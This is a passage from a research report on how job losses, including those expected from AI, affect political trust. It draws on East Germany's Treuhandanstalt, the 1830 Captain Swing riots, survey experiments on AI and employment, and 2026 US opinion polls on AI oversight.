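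The unemployed could not account for the whole fall in trust. Each would have had to lose 73 points (3.65 / 0.05), but average trust in national parliaments before the crisis was only 45. Most of the fall must have come from people who still had work or were not looking for it.

The results for older Europeans support this. Many people over 60 have retired and have no job to lose, but their trust in parliament fell the most. They may have worried about their children or noticed shops closing. They may also have lost income, for instance through pension cuts.

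A region that loses many jobs usually also has falling wages, lower tax revenue and worse public services, and a regional estimate includes the effects of all of these on trust. A panel study is meant to isolate the effect of a person's own layoff. Both estimates can be right because they measure different things. The regional estimate is more relevant for predicting a country's trust after mass job loss, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if a government kept incomes and services intact while jobs disappeared.

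Regional comparisons can also miss effects. Anelli and colleagues point out that automation creates winners and losers in the same place. Suppose AI raises the pay of half a city's lawyers, whose trust in government rises by 2 points, and replaces the other half, whose trust falls by 2 points. The average trust among the city's lawyers does not change, so the comparison misses both effects. Comparing regions would also miss a fall in trust that was equal in every region, for example after news of AI layoffs.

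### Regions exposed to AI

Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI, sorting places by how exposed local jobs are to it. So far they have mostly studied votes and economic outcomes rather than trust.

The places most exposed to AI differ politically from those most exposed to imports and robots. Brookings compared counties' exposure to AI with their votes in the 2024 presidential election. According to Fortune (2026), many of the most exposed places vote heavily Democratic, including Manhattan, the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle's King County, although swing states such as Arizona and Georgia also have high exposure. In Massachusetts, New York, California and Washington, D.C., between 13% and 17% of workers are exposed.

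In June 2026, Fortune interpreted New York's primary as a sign that Democratic-leaning professionals were already voting out of frustration with their economic prospects. One election in one city cannot show that, since New Yorkers have many other reasons to be frustrated, including rents. The Brookings map cannot show it either, because it compares AI exposure with votes at only one point in time, and educated cities voted Democratic before ChatGPT existed.

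The limited evidence on how votes changed points away from a backlash. In the American presidential elections of 2020 and 2024, places that adopted more AI seem to have moved toward the Democrats, partly because their economies improved and partly because new jobs attracted educated workers who lean left. In western Europe, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Robots had nearly the opposite effect. Workers exposed to AI tend to be better paid, and many may still expect to gain from it.

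These results describe a time when AI had displaced few people, so they are weak evidence of how the same workers would react to losing their jobs. Exposure is also a prediction rather than a record of what happened. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that exposure scores may change as the technology spreads and that regional data cannot follow individual workers from one job to another. It also warns that spillovers blur the comparison, because many people commute or move between regions and a shock in one region can reach its neighbours through suppliers.

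AI layoffs may also be more spread out than those from a plant closure. A bank that replaces its call centres with software may cut staff in a dozen regions at once. Job losses would then vary less from region to region, so even a large effect on trust could be hard to detect by comparing regions.

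## Historical cases in which people knew whom to blame

Few laid-off workers in the regional studies had anyone obvious to blame. In East Germany after 1990, however, one government agency, the Treuhandanstalt (Trust Agency), decided which firms to sell and which to close, and almost everyone knew its name. Its case is therefore a rare chance to see whether job loss does more damage when people can hold an institution responsible.

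### The agency that sold East Germany's industry

East Germany's last communist-led government set up the Treuhand agency in March 1990, less than four months after the Berlin Wall fell, to look after the country's state-owned firms. Civil rights activists had wanted to give every citizen a share in them, but the government did not adopt the idea. In June the first freely elected parliament told the agency to privatise the firms. When it began work on 1 July, it was responsible for about 8,500 companies with 4.1 million employees, a quarter of the population, according to *Privatizations Spark Socialist Backlash* (Hager, Hennicke and colleagues, 2022).

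On the same day, the West German Deutschmark became East Germany's currency. Until then, four East German marks had bought about one Deutschmark, but wages were converted at one to one. A worker who earned 1,000 East German marks a month had cost about 250 Deutschmarks and now cost 1,000. Most firms became unprofitable overnight, as Kellermann explains. They already had outdated machines and too many workers, and their customers in eastern Europe now had to pay in a hard currency. Economists had warned of mass layoffs, but many East Germans had demonstrated for the one-to-one rate, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government wanted a quick union. The two governments' decision did much of the damage, but the agency that dealt with the consequences took much of the blame.

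Between 2.5 and 3 million jobs, out of a workforce of about 8.5 million, had disappeared by the time the agency closed at the end of 1994. Unemployment rose from close to zero in 1989 to 15.7% in 1994.

The sales were meant to pay for rebuilding the economy, but they brought in only about 67 billion marks, and the Treuhandanstalt ended with a deficit of 256.4 billion, according to *Closing the Treuhandanstalt* from German History in Documents and Images. *Economic Collapse and a New Beginning after 1990* (2020), from the same collection, also puts the deficit at 256 billion, an average loss of 17 million marks per company. Kellermann gives roughly 200 million marks, probably a slip for billions.

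In June 1990 all 114 of the agency's staff were East Germans. By March 1992 it had 3,930 employees, and although only about 30% came from West Germany, they held most of the senior posts. West German firms had sent many of these managers. West German investors bought 51% of the companies, including most of the largest and most productive. In Greifswald, two managers of a state meat company had bank approval for a loan to buy it, but the agency sold it to a West German investor.

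Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised East Germans that their region would become "flourishing landscapes" within three to five years. Investors who bought firms there pledged to provide 1.5 million jobs, but the early contracts contained no penalties for breaking these pledges. In 1992 Birgit Breuel, president of the Treuhand, the agency that sold the firms, estimated that 20–30% of the promised jobs had never appeared.

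Protests began in 1990, and 60,000 people demonstrated in March 1991. Hager and colleagues cite a count of 1,032 protests in East Germany between 1990 and 1993, most against privatisation. On 1 April 1991, someone shot and killed Breuel's predecessor, the West German manager Detlev Rohwedder, at his home. A left-wing terrorist group claimed responsibility, but the case remains unsolved.

The most famous protest took place at a potash mine that employed about 1,000 people in Bischofferode, a village in Thuringia. The agency merged the mine with a West German competitor, which decided to close it. In 1993 the miners occupied the mine under the slogan "Bischofferode is everywhere", went on hunger strike for 81 days and demanded to see the documents on the sale. The mine closed anyway. Nobody has established how profitable it was, but the miners believed that the competitor had bought it in order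 to shut it down.

Parliament had little control over the agency in its first years. A subcommittee of about a dozen members monitored it, and the agency negotiated sales in confidence because its managers thought public debate would distort them. Scandals followed, including one in which a branch director in Halle took more than 4.5 million marks in kickbacks. Parliament opened an inquiry in 1993, and the agency's top managers nearly resigned together over demands for their files. The governing parties on the inquiry called the agency's work a success, while the opposition called it a catastrophe.

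### Workers who lost their jobs

Kellermann studied how these layoffs affected people's attitudes using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. He counted East Germans as having lost a job to the agency if an employer laid them off or closed down between July 1990 and December 1994. About a fifth of the sample met this definition. Kellermann compared their later answers with those of East Germans of similar age, education and income who had not lost a job this way.

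The table gives the differences in percentage points. The last column shows the same comparison for East Germans who lost their jobs between 2000 and 2004, long after the agency closed.

| Outcome | Share of all East Germans in the survey | Lost a job in 1990–94 | Lost a job in 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that people can generally be trusted | 56% | −7.0 | +2.1 |
| Has a high interest in politics | 33% | −3.2 | −3.4 |
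| Prefers a radical party | 7% | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Identifies with no party | 68% | +3.3 | +4.3 |

People who lost their jobs in the early 1990s were also less satisfied with their lives and less likely to feel in control of them. Kellermann followed their political attitudes until 2020 and concludes that the damage lasted for up to 30 years. That is too strong for social trust, because the survey asked about it in 2003, 2008, 2013 and 2018, and the difference is clear only in 2003 and 2008.

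Kellermann argues that the agency's role must have mattered because later layoffs had no similar effect. The estimates for the 2000–04 layoffs are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but only because they are imprecise. The estimates for political interest and for having no party are as large as those for the agency's layoffs. The later layoffs therefore offer some support for the idea that blame damages social trust, but almost none for the idea that blame explains people's withdrawal from politics.

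The comparison with West Germany is better evidence. Kellermann had data on some East Germans from before and after they lost their jobs between 1991 and 1995. Their interest in politics fell slightly, by 0.05 points on a four-point scale, and they became about three percentage points more likely to identify with no party. West Germans who lost their jobs in the same years showed neither change, which fits the null results for ordinary unemployment in Switzerland and elsewhere. But West Germans also had a much better chance of finding new work and had lived with the risk of unemployment for decades, so blame was not the only difference between the two groups.

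The research has two larger gaps. The survey did not include East Germans before 1990, so it cannot show whether the people who lost their jobs already trusted others less under communism. The study also measured trust only in other people, not in government, parliament or the agency, and did not ask people whom they blamed.

Hans Lueders studied satisfaction with democracy, a measure closer to political trust. In *When Democracy Brings Insecurity* (2022), he found that high regional unemployment in the early 1990s had a lasting effect on East Germans' satisfaction. In a survey experiment, economic insecurity affected satisfaction with democracy more among East Germans than among West Germans. Panel data show a stronger link among East Germans who had suffered more hardship after reunification, and surveys from before reunification show no such pattern. The hardship seems to have kept many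 East Germans' support for democracy dependent on how the economy is doing, the kind of support David Easton called "specific".

### Anger at layoffs or at the winners

The agency's critics may have resented the layoffs, the corruption or the sale of East German property to West Germans. Hager and colleagues tried to separate these grievances using votes for the Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS), the renamed communist party that had ruled East Germany. They compared how the party's vote changed between 1990 and 1994 in municipalities where the agency had sold, closed or returned different shares of firms. Returned firms went to the owners from whom the Nazis or the communists had taken them, or to those owners' heirs.

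The PDS, successor to East Germany's ruling communist party, gained about 1.5 percentage points more where the Treuhand, the privatisation agency, had sold every firm than where it had returned every firm. This extra gain was a small part of the party's recovery from 11% of the East German vote to nearly 20%. It was no larger where privatisation had cost more jobs, or in the region around Halle, where corruption was most notorious. There was no extra gain where East German managers had bought their own firms. Hager and colleagues conclude that voters objected mainly to a system that seemed to reward West Germans rather than effort.

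This is some of the best evidence that visible winners matter in themselves, but it has weaknesses. East German managers mostly bought small companies, whose sales might have angered few people whoever bought them. Closures also raised the PDS vote, although a closed firm has no new owner to resent. And because the PDS campaigned against the agency, a vote for it could reflect either distrust or agreement with the party's policies.

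Kellermann's results for municipalities do not fully fit this conclusion. Municipalities that lost ten more jobs per 100 inhabitants gave radical-left parties about 1.6 points more of the vote, and gave fewer votes to Kohl's Christian Democrats and their coalition partner. Kellermann compared places with different job losses, while Hager and colleagues followed changes within the same places, which rules out more rival explanations. Kellermann also changed position on what drove individual workers' attitudes. Kellermann (2021) attributed them to nostalgia and disappointment rather than financial grievances. The 2022 version gives economic grievances as the main cause, because the effects were stronger among people from better-off households, who had more to lose.

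By 1998 the effect of the sales on the PDS vote had disappeared. Hager and colleagues think this may be partly because the agency closed in a televised ceremony at the end of 1994. Its remaining work went to a successor called the Federal Agency for Special Tasks Related to Unification, a name that one senior official said was deliberately obscure. But the original name was still useful to politicians in 2019, a generation after the sales, when the radical-left party Die Linke and the radical-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) both campaigned on the agency's record. Kellermann found that the radical right did no better in places that had lost more jobs because of the agency, so the AfD seems to have drawn on a shared memory rather than on the votes of laid-off workers.

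### The threshing machines of 1830

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent, England, began to riot against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. More than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties over two years. The labourers knew who had bought the machines. They burned farmhouses and sent farmers and landlords threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing".

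Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to map threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without one. Because farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, but no fewer riots before then.

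An estimate that uses soil to predict where farmers adopted threshing machines attributes about 6.5 more riots to each additional machine, versus about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The records miss most machines, so each recorded machine probably stands for several. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements that mentioned one. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest.

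Labourers who could find other work rioted less. Near manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as further away. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that people who know whom to blame turn to unrest mainly when they have no other way to earn a living.

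The rioters also turned on officials who had nothing to do with the machines. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) quotes an account by Caprettini and Voth in which rioters drove out overseers of the poor, the parish officials responsible for relief. No surveys of trust exist for the period, so nobody knows whether the labourers rejected the government as a whole or only the local officials who had failed them.

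The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them. Parliament did not attempt a bargain over the machinery like the one dockworkers struck in the twentieth century. The riots did help bring about political reform, according to research that Caprettini and Voth cite, and in 1832 Parliament extended the right to vote. But the new voters were mostly middle-class men, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

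The riots may also have slowed the technology. The 2017 version of Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* found that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas where people rioted. The published article leaves this finding out, so the finding is weak evidence that angry workers can delay a new technology for long.

### What AI's overseers share with the Treuhandanstalt

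Four features of the agency could explain why it attracted so much anger. AI companies share more of them than public bodies do.

| Feature | Treuhandanstalt | AI companies | Public overseers of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided which jobs to cut | Yes, by selling and closing firms | Only for their own staff | No, though legislatures could restrict layoffs |
| Outsiders in charge | West German managers | Mostly American companies, which are foreign to workers elsewhere | Usually not, though some Europeans may see EU bodies this way |
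| Broken promises | Kohl's "flourishing landscapes" and the buyers' job pledges | Some promise great prosperity, but some also warn of mass unemployment | Few promises about jobs so far |
| Visible winners | West German buyers | Owners, investors and highly paid staff | No obvious ones |

The greatest difference from the Treuhandanstalt is that no AI overseer decides to lay people off in other organisations, so an AI safety institute should be harder to blame. People could still blame one, as East Germans blamed the Treuhandanstalt for losses that came largely from an exchange rate it had not chosen. A safety institute that approved a model shortly before a wave of layoffs could become the best-known name connected with them.

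Governments might even welcome having an agency take the blame. The political scientist Wolfgang Seibel described the Treuhandanstalt as a lightning rod that absorbed East Germans' frustration and so protected the political system. Kohl's coalition kept its majority in the October 1994 federal election. But the protection was incomplete, since the governing parties did worse where more jobs had disappeared, and East Germans who had lost their jobs were less interested in politics years later.

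Secrecy and staffing are closer parallels. The agency negotiated sales in private and hired managers from the industry that bought the firms, which made it easy to believe that it served the buyers. Government AI institutes depend on AI companies' cooperation and need staff whose expertise is found mainly in those companies. Even an honest institute could therefore seem to serve those companies in the eyes of someone who has just lost a job, especially if it kept its findings confidential.

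Resentment of the winners is probably the part of this history that applies best to AI. Threshing machines, like AI, raised output per worker while reducing what workers earned, which is the situation Andrew Hall expects to cause the most anger. The sales to East German managers are tentative evidence that people object less when the gains go to someone local. If so, trust may depend on who owns the companies that profit from AI as well as on how many jobs disappear.

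East Germany is a poor guide to how large or lasting the effect would be. East Germans had lived under dictatorships since 1933, and for most of them the agency was among their first experiences of democratic government and a market economy. It also closed factories while the whole economy was collapsing. Citizens of older democracies have had more time to form an attachment to their political system that can survive a bad policy. But their AI institutes are only a few years old and have had little time to earn loyalty.

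A government could also give one agency the power to approve or refuse layoffs caused by AI, similar to the power a Dutch agency already has over economic dismissals. This could save some jobs, but workers whose dismissals the agency approved would know whom to blame.

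## Survey experiments on AI, jobs and trust

Most people who worry about AI have not lost anything to it yet, unlike the East German workers whose factories were sold or the labourers who faced threshing machines in 1830. Researchers can use survey experiments to test how people react to the prospect. Most of these experiments measure which policies people want, but one measured trust in democracy and found that it falls when people read that AI will replace workers.

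### Expecting AI to replace workers

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI mainly replaces workers were less satisfied with democracy and took less part in technology-related politics than those who thought it mainly creates jobs. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology, and personal characteristics such as age.

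The average respondent leaned only slightly towards the gloomy view. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average as 3.16 on a five-point scale and calls that "well above" the midpoint of 3, which overstates the difference. The survey is also old. Tognetti's *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026) dates the interviews to April and May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT came out and during a pandemic that gave Europeans other reasons to be unhappy with their governments.

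A survey like this cannot show whether distrust or worry came first. Distrust came before worry in Haugsgjerd and Kumlin's Norwegian panel, and Europeans who were already dissatisfied may likewise have expected AI to turn out badly.

Granulo and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Each participant read about a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. Those who read about the loss of jobs reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved politically in how AI develops. The American experiment repeated the British one and found the same pattern. The researchers had registered both in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

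ScienceBlog calls the effect on trust "very large" but gives no number. By the usual convention, even a "large" effect is at least 0.8 standard deviations. Bauer's largest estimate for the effect of becoming unemployed is about 0.12 standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the ten-point scale. The two kinds of study probably measure different things, since a short text about the future is unlikely to do more than six times as much lasting damage to trust as a layoff.

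Participants reported an "erosion" of trust while thinking about an imagined future. Some may have been expressing reasonable pessimism about what mass job loss would do to democracy, without trusting their own parliament any less than before.

The experiments also had no comparison group that read nothing, so they can't show how much of the gap in trust came from the gloomy text lowering it and how much from the hopeful text raising it. For example, if trust normally averaged 5.0, but averaged 4.9 after the gloomy text and 5.4 after the hopeful one, the gloomy text would account for only 0.1 of the 0.5-point gap. These numbers are invented, and the true split could go the other way.

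The experiments also cannot show whether people must blame somebody before they lose trust, because the two futures differed in what happened to jobs, not in who was responsible. In the University of Vienna's announcement of the results, Raff suggests that a technology that changes the whole economy can undermine confidence in the whole political system, and adds that this needs further research. The study supports one assumption in the illustrative three-group sum, that people can lose trust merely by coming to believe that AI replaces work, but it does not reliably show how much trust they lose.

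### Political messages, and how long they last

A larger experiment is more informative about how long such reactions last. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Some read nothing, and the others read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

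Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most voters read a speech. The table shows how each statement changed their answers, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing. An asterisk marks results statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
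|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6* | −2.9* | −3.0* |
| Balanced | +4.0* | +5.5* | −3.5* |
| Pessimistic | +6.7* | +12.1* | +0.8 |

Among people who read no message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue makes people less likely to act, which would help explain why party leaders had said so little about it. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that hopeful and mixed messages made people less willing to sign, while the pessimistic one made no clear difference.

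The pessimistic statement did raise willingness to sign the pessimistic petition among people over 65, by 7.7 points. The researchers tested many subgroups, but this estimate is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Older people also reacted most strongly in Algan and colleagues' study of European regions. People who have already retired may therefore be the most willing supporters of a campaign about AI and jobs.

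Saying yes to a petition in a survey is also much easier than signing it. Only about 3% of the sample signed on the website, and the researchers could not tell which statement those people had read.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, so people had a lot of other news to think about. The second survey was also too small to rule out a weaker lasting effect. With about 750 people in each group, a simple comparison between two groups would have had roughly a three in four chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect if it had persisted in full, and about a one in four chance of detecting an effect half that size.

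If reactions to a text fade this quickly, the British and American experiments on trust probably recorded a change in specific support. In a real wave of layoffs, the news would keep coming. Someone who reads about job losses every week for two years could lose more trust before recovering from the last loss, and an experiment that uses a single text can't measure that.

Battiston and colleagues also asked about trust in the government, political parties, unions and "tech tycoons". The answers could show whether gloomy messages about AI turn people against the government or against the companies, but the main text of their paper does not report them.

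### Warnings with a date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people would react more strongly to the threat of job loss from AI if it seemed closer. In March 2024 they gave 2,440 American adults a text in which experts predicted that advances in AI could replace workers in jobs ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Three groups saw different dates for this (2026, 2030 or 2060) and a fourth saw no date, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

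Shorter timelines did not generally make people more concerned about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining programmes. Taken together, the three warnings made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology but did not change their policy preferences.

Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that this date seemed more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). That is plausible, since in early 2024 it was hard to believe that AI would replace nurses within two years, and 2026 is nearly over without mass displacement. The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a comparison between two of them could reliably detect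 only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more.

Earlier experiments mostly gave similar results. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes studies in which Zhang gave people information about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job. The information changed their beliefs about automation but not which policies they wanted. By contrast, Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that telling American workers the probability of job loss in their occupation changed how much tax and government support they preferred. They also found that workers who feared automation more tended to hold more populist attitudes, though this is only a correlation.

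Arntz and co-authors (2022) told people about scientific evidence that automation has no net effect on employment. This lowered their concern on average, but changed their policy views in different and sometimes opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand. Fear of automation was also closely linked to trust in government, especially in the United States.

In the University of Vienna's announcement, Granulo recommends telling the public that AI's effect on work is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. The experiments tested a different message, that AI creates jobs, which is a forecast and may be wrong. East Germans had heard a confident forecast from Helmut Kohl, and its failure gave them one more reason to be angry. Telling people they have a choice might keep their trust for longer, but only if they can then point to something that the choice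 changed.

### Watching AI work, and working with it

People may react more strongly to seeing a machine do their own work than to reading about machines in general. In *What If You See It?* (2025), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the core task they do most often in their jobs. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

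An earlier experiment by Aina Gallego and colleagues, summarised by Haslberger and colleagues, gave a similar result. Information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technology down but not for compensating workers.

Margalit found nearly the reverse among Americans who had lost a job, who then wanted more welfare spending. Perhaps people who still have a job favour rules that would stop machines from replacing them, while people who have lost one need income because such rules come too late. If so, demand for restrictions on AI might be strongest before mass layoffs and give way to demand for benefits afterwards. But the two kinds of study looked at different people and different threats, and nobody has followed the same workers from watching the video to losing a job.

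Using AI can have the opposite effect from watching it. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts to do three office tasks: improve an email about a dispute at work, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

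Participants in the ChatGPT group did not think their own jobs were at greater risk. They saw AI as more beneficial to themselves and to society, were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, and were less likely to support government limits on its use. But they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to gain from the technology but worried about people who would not.

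Hartley and colleagues found that American workers who use AI more see a greater risk of losing their jobs to it. But in the British experiment, a short session with ChatGPT caused no such fear, so the fear may take months of use to develop, if use causes it at all. The session took place in 2023, when people could see that ChatGPT helped with an email but could not do a whole job. Workers who watch a current AI agent complete a day's work might react more like the participants who saw the videos.

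### AI compared with offshoring

In *Who Can Assert Ownership over Automation?* (2024), Sophie Borwein and colleagues tested how voters respond to candidates who promise to protect workers. According to a summary by Battiston and colleagues, these promises won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring, in which a company moves jobs to another country.

This fits the East German evidence. Hager and colleagues concluded that voters there resented sales to West Germans more than the job losses themselves. Offshoring also gives work to a visible outsider, whereas a machine in the same office does not. The comparison may change if people outside the United States come to see AI as something American companies are doing to them, because a candidate could then attack a foreign firm instead of a technology.

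In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. They grouped respondents by their answers to eight questions about how AI affects companies, consumers and workers. The largest group (37.5%) thought companies would profit from AI while workers lost jobs and pay and consumers got worse products at higher prices. Another 33.5% thought AI would improve workers' skills and the quality of products. The rest were uncertain or expected little to change.

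Respondents could choose up to three policies from a list of ten. People in the largest group were more likely than the optimists to choose taxing and regulating AI, and to choose reducing immigration. The optimists more often chose education and retraining. The pessimists were also more likely than the optimists to have voted for Donald Trump in the United States, but in Canada they were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democrats. Those votes were cast in 2020 and 2021, so views of ChatGPT cannot have caused them. But they suggest that the belief that AI destroys jobs could help the right in one country and the left in another, much as Chinese imports moved American counties in opposite political directions.

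In a small experiment within the survey, some respondents read about AI's potential benefits for different types of workers before answering. This made no substantial difference to their views of AI's economic effects.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments mostly measure different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Granulo and colleagues asked about trust in democracy, while Menon and Zhang asked about worries and policies. A person can read that AI will take many jobs, think less of a political system that allows it, and still have no new opinion on basic income. People need some idea of what would work to choose a policy, and few have one. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% of respondents knew that language models work by prediction.

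The studies conflict on political engagement. In the experiments by Granulo and colleagues, people who read the gloomy text were less willing to get involved than those who read the hopeful one. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people who read the pessimistic statement were about four percentage points more willing to sign a petition than those who read the optimistic one.

The most likely reason is that the invented politician offered a remedy. The pessimistic statement predicted job losses and then promised to protect workers, and the petition gave readers a way to act. The future in which AI eliminates jobs was only a forecast. Haugsgjerd and Kumlin's Norwegian results are consistent with this explanation, since trust there depended more on how people rated public services than on job loss. A better experiment would describe the same job losses to everyone and add a credible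 government response for half of them. If trust fell only in the group without a response, governments could limit the loss of trust even if they could not prevent the layoffs.

How personal the material is also seems to matter, though not consistently. A video of AI doing people's own work affected their support for restrictions, and Golin and Rauh's occupation-specific figures affected views on tax, but Zhang's job-specific information changed no policy views. All of these treatments are mild compared with a layoff, and they reach people who have already heard a lot about AI and jobs. Battiston and colleagues found that 66% of participants who read no statement already expected AI to reduce employment, and that the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. As more people come to expect job losses, another warning will have less effect,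 even if the expectation itself is doing damage.

Finally, most of the null results are old given how fast AI is changing. The fieldwork for Haslberger, Borwein, Menon and Battiston ran from July 2023 to November 2024, before Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their evidence on young workers in occupations exposed to AI and before AI systems could do a day's programming without help. At the time, a text about AI taking jobs was a prediction of something few readers had seen. The same text might have a larger effect on someone whose team has stopped hiring.

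### Fear for jobs and support for safety measures

None of these experiments tested whether fears about jobs change support for rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes. The automation tax and AI regulation that workers wanted after watching the videos could take many forms. A worker who wants to slow the use of AI in the office may not care whether AI labs test their models for dangerous abilities.

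There is better evidence on the reverse question, whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about job loss. They did not in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, which had more than 10,000 participants according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The warnings did raise concern about catastrophe, but people remained more worried about present harms. Unions and other groups concerned with work therefore have little reason to fear that safety advocates will draw attention away from job loss. But if layoffs made job loss even more prominent, legislators could still put off safety measures, as Leicht fears.

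In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for a category of policies that combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with breaking up large technology companies. This is a small reason for optimism, because thinking about AI and the economy may be enough to make people want more control over the industry. But the category mixes safety with competition policy, and the increase was probably as short-lived as the other effects on policy views.

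A newer trial could add evidence on how people respond to information about who gains from AI. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the economists Nicolas Bottan and Marcel Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated idea in economics. Near the end of the survey, half of the participants learn that economists think AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that wealthy households own most of these assets. Participants then answer questions about inequality and taxes on capital.

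That last step comes close to testing Andrew Hall's theory that people resent the winners of a boom. An increase in support for taxing capital would suggest that knowing who gains matters separately from knowing who loses work. Participants also answer questions on regulating AI, before they learn about ownership. The registry entry, last updated on 18 June 2026, contains no results and does not list trust in institutions as an outcome.

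## Opinion polls on who should oversee AI

Unlike survey experiments, which show how people react to a text about AI and jobs, polls record what people already think. In autumn 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to act, but many of them trusted neither main party to do so well.

### What people expect AI to do to jobs

Americans expect AI to make the economy grow without creating jobs. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026), Berkowitz reports on an online poll of more than 7,300 US adults, conducted between 1 and 26 October. Respondents who thought AI would speed up growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but pessimists led by 30 points on whether AI would create more jobs. Optimists led on growth alone among the six topics, which also included quality of life and new data centres.

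Andrew Hall thinks voters would resent this kind of boom, but people can expect one without being angry about it.

AI experts are less pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on jobs. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of a yearly review of AI, includes a survey in which 64% of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Among AI experts, 19% expected more jobs and another 33% expected little change. The pessimism extends well beyond the United States. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a 37-country survey titled *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*.

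In an August 2026 survey of young American adults that Berkowitz cites, more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. This need not mean that AI has displaced far more workers than the payroll data show. If AI had displaced 1% of workers and each young adult knew 30 workers, about 26% would know at least one displaced person (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). The answers also depend on respondents' own judgement of why a job disappeared.

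### Governments and regulators

The best recent figures on trust come from the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the center's interviews with 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September. The center recruits its panel randomly, which makes the sample more reliable than a sample of volunteers. The margin of error is 2.9 points.

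Only 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI.

The president's rating mostly measures specific support, since a Democrat who disapproves of Trump's AI policy might approve of the next president's. Partisanship explains less of the 39%, because these respondents rejected both sides. But they might have said the same about health care or housing, so the figure does not show that AI itself has damaged trust.

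The questions were about the president and the parties, so the answers also show little about public opinion of specialist bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many respondents have probably never heard of the center. If so, its reputation may depend at first on what people think of the politicians in charge.

### AI companies

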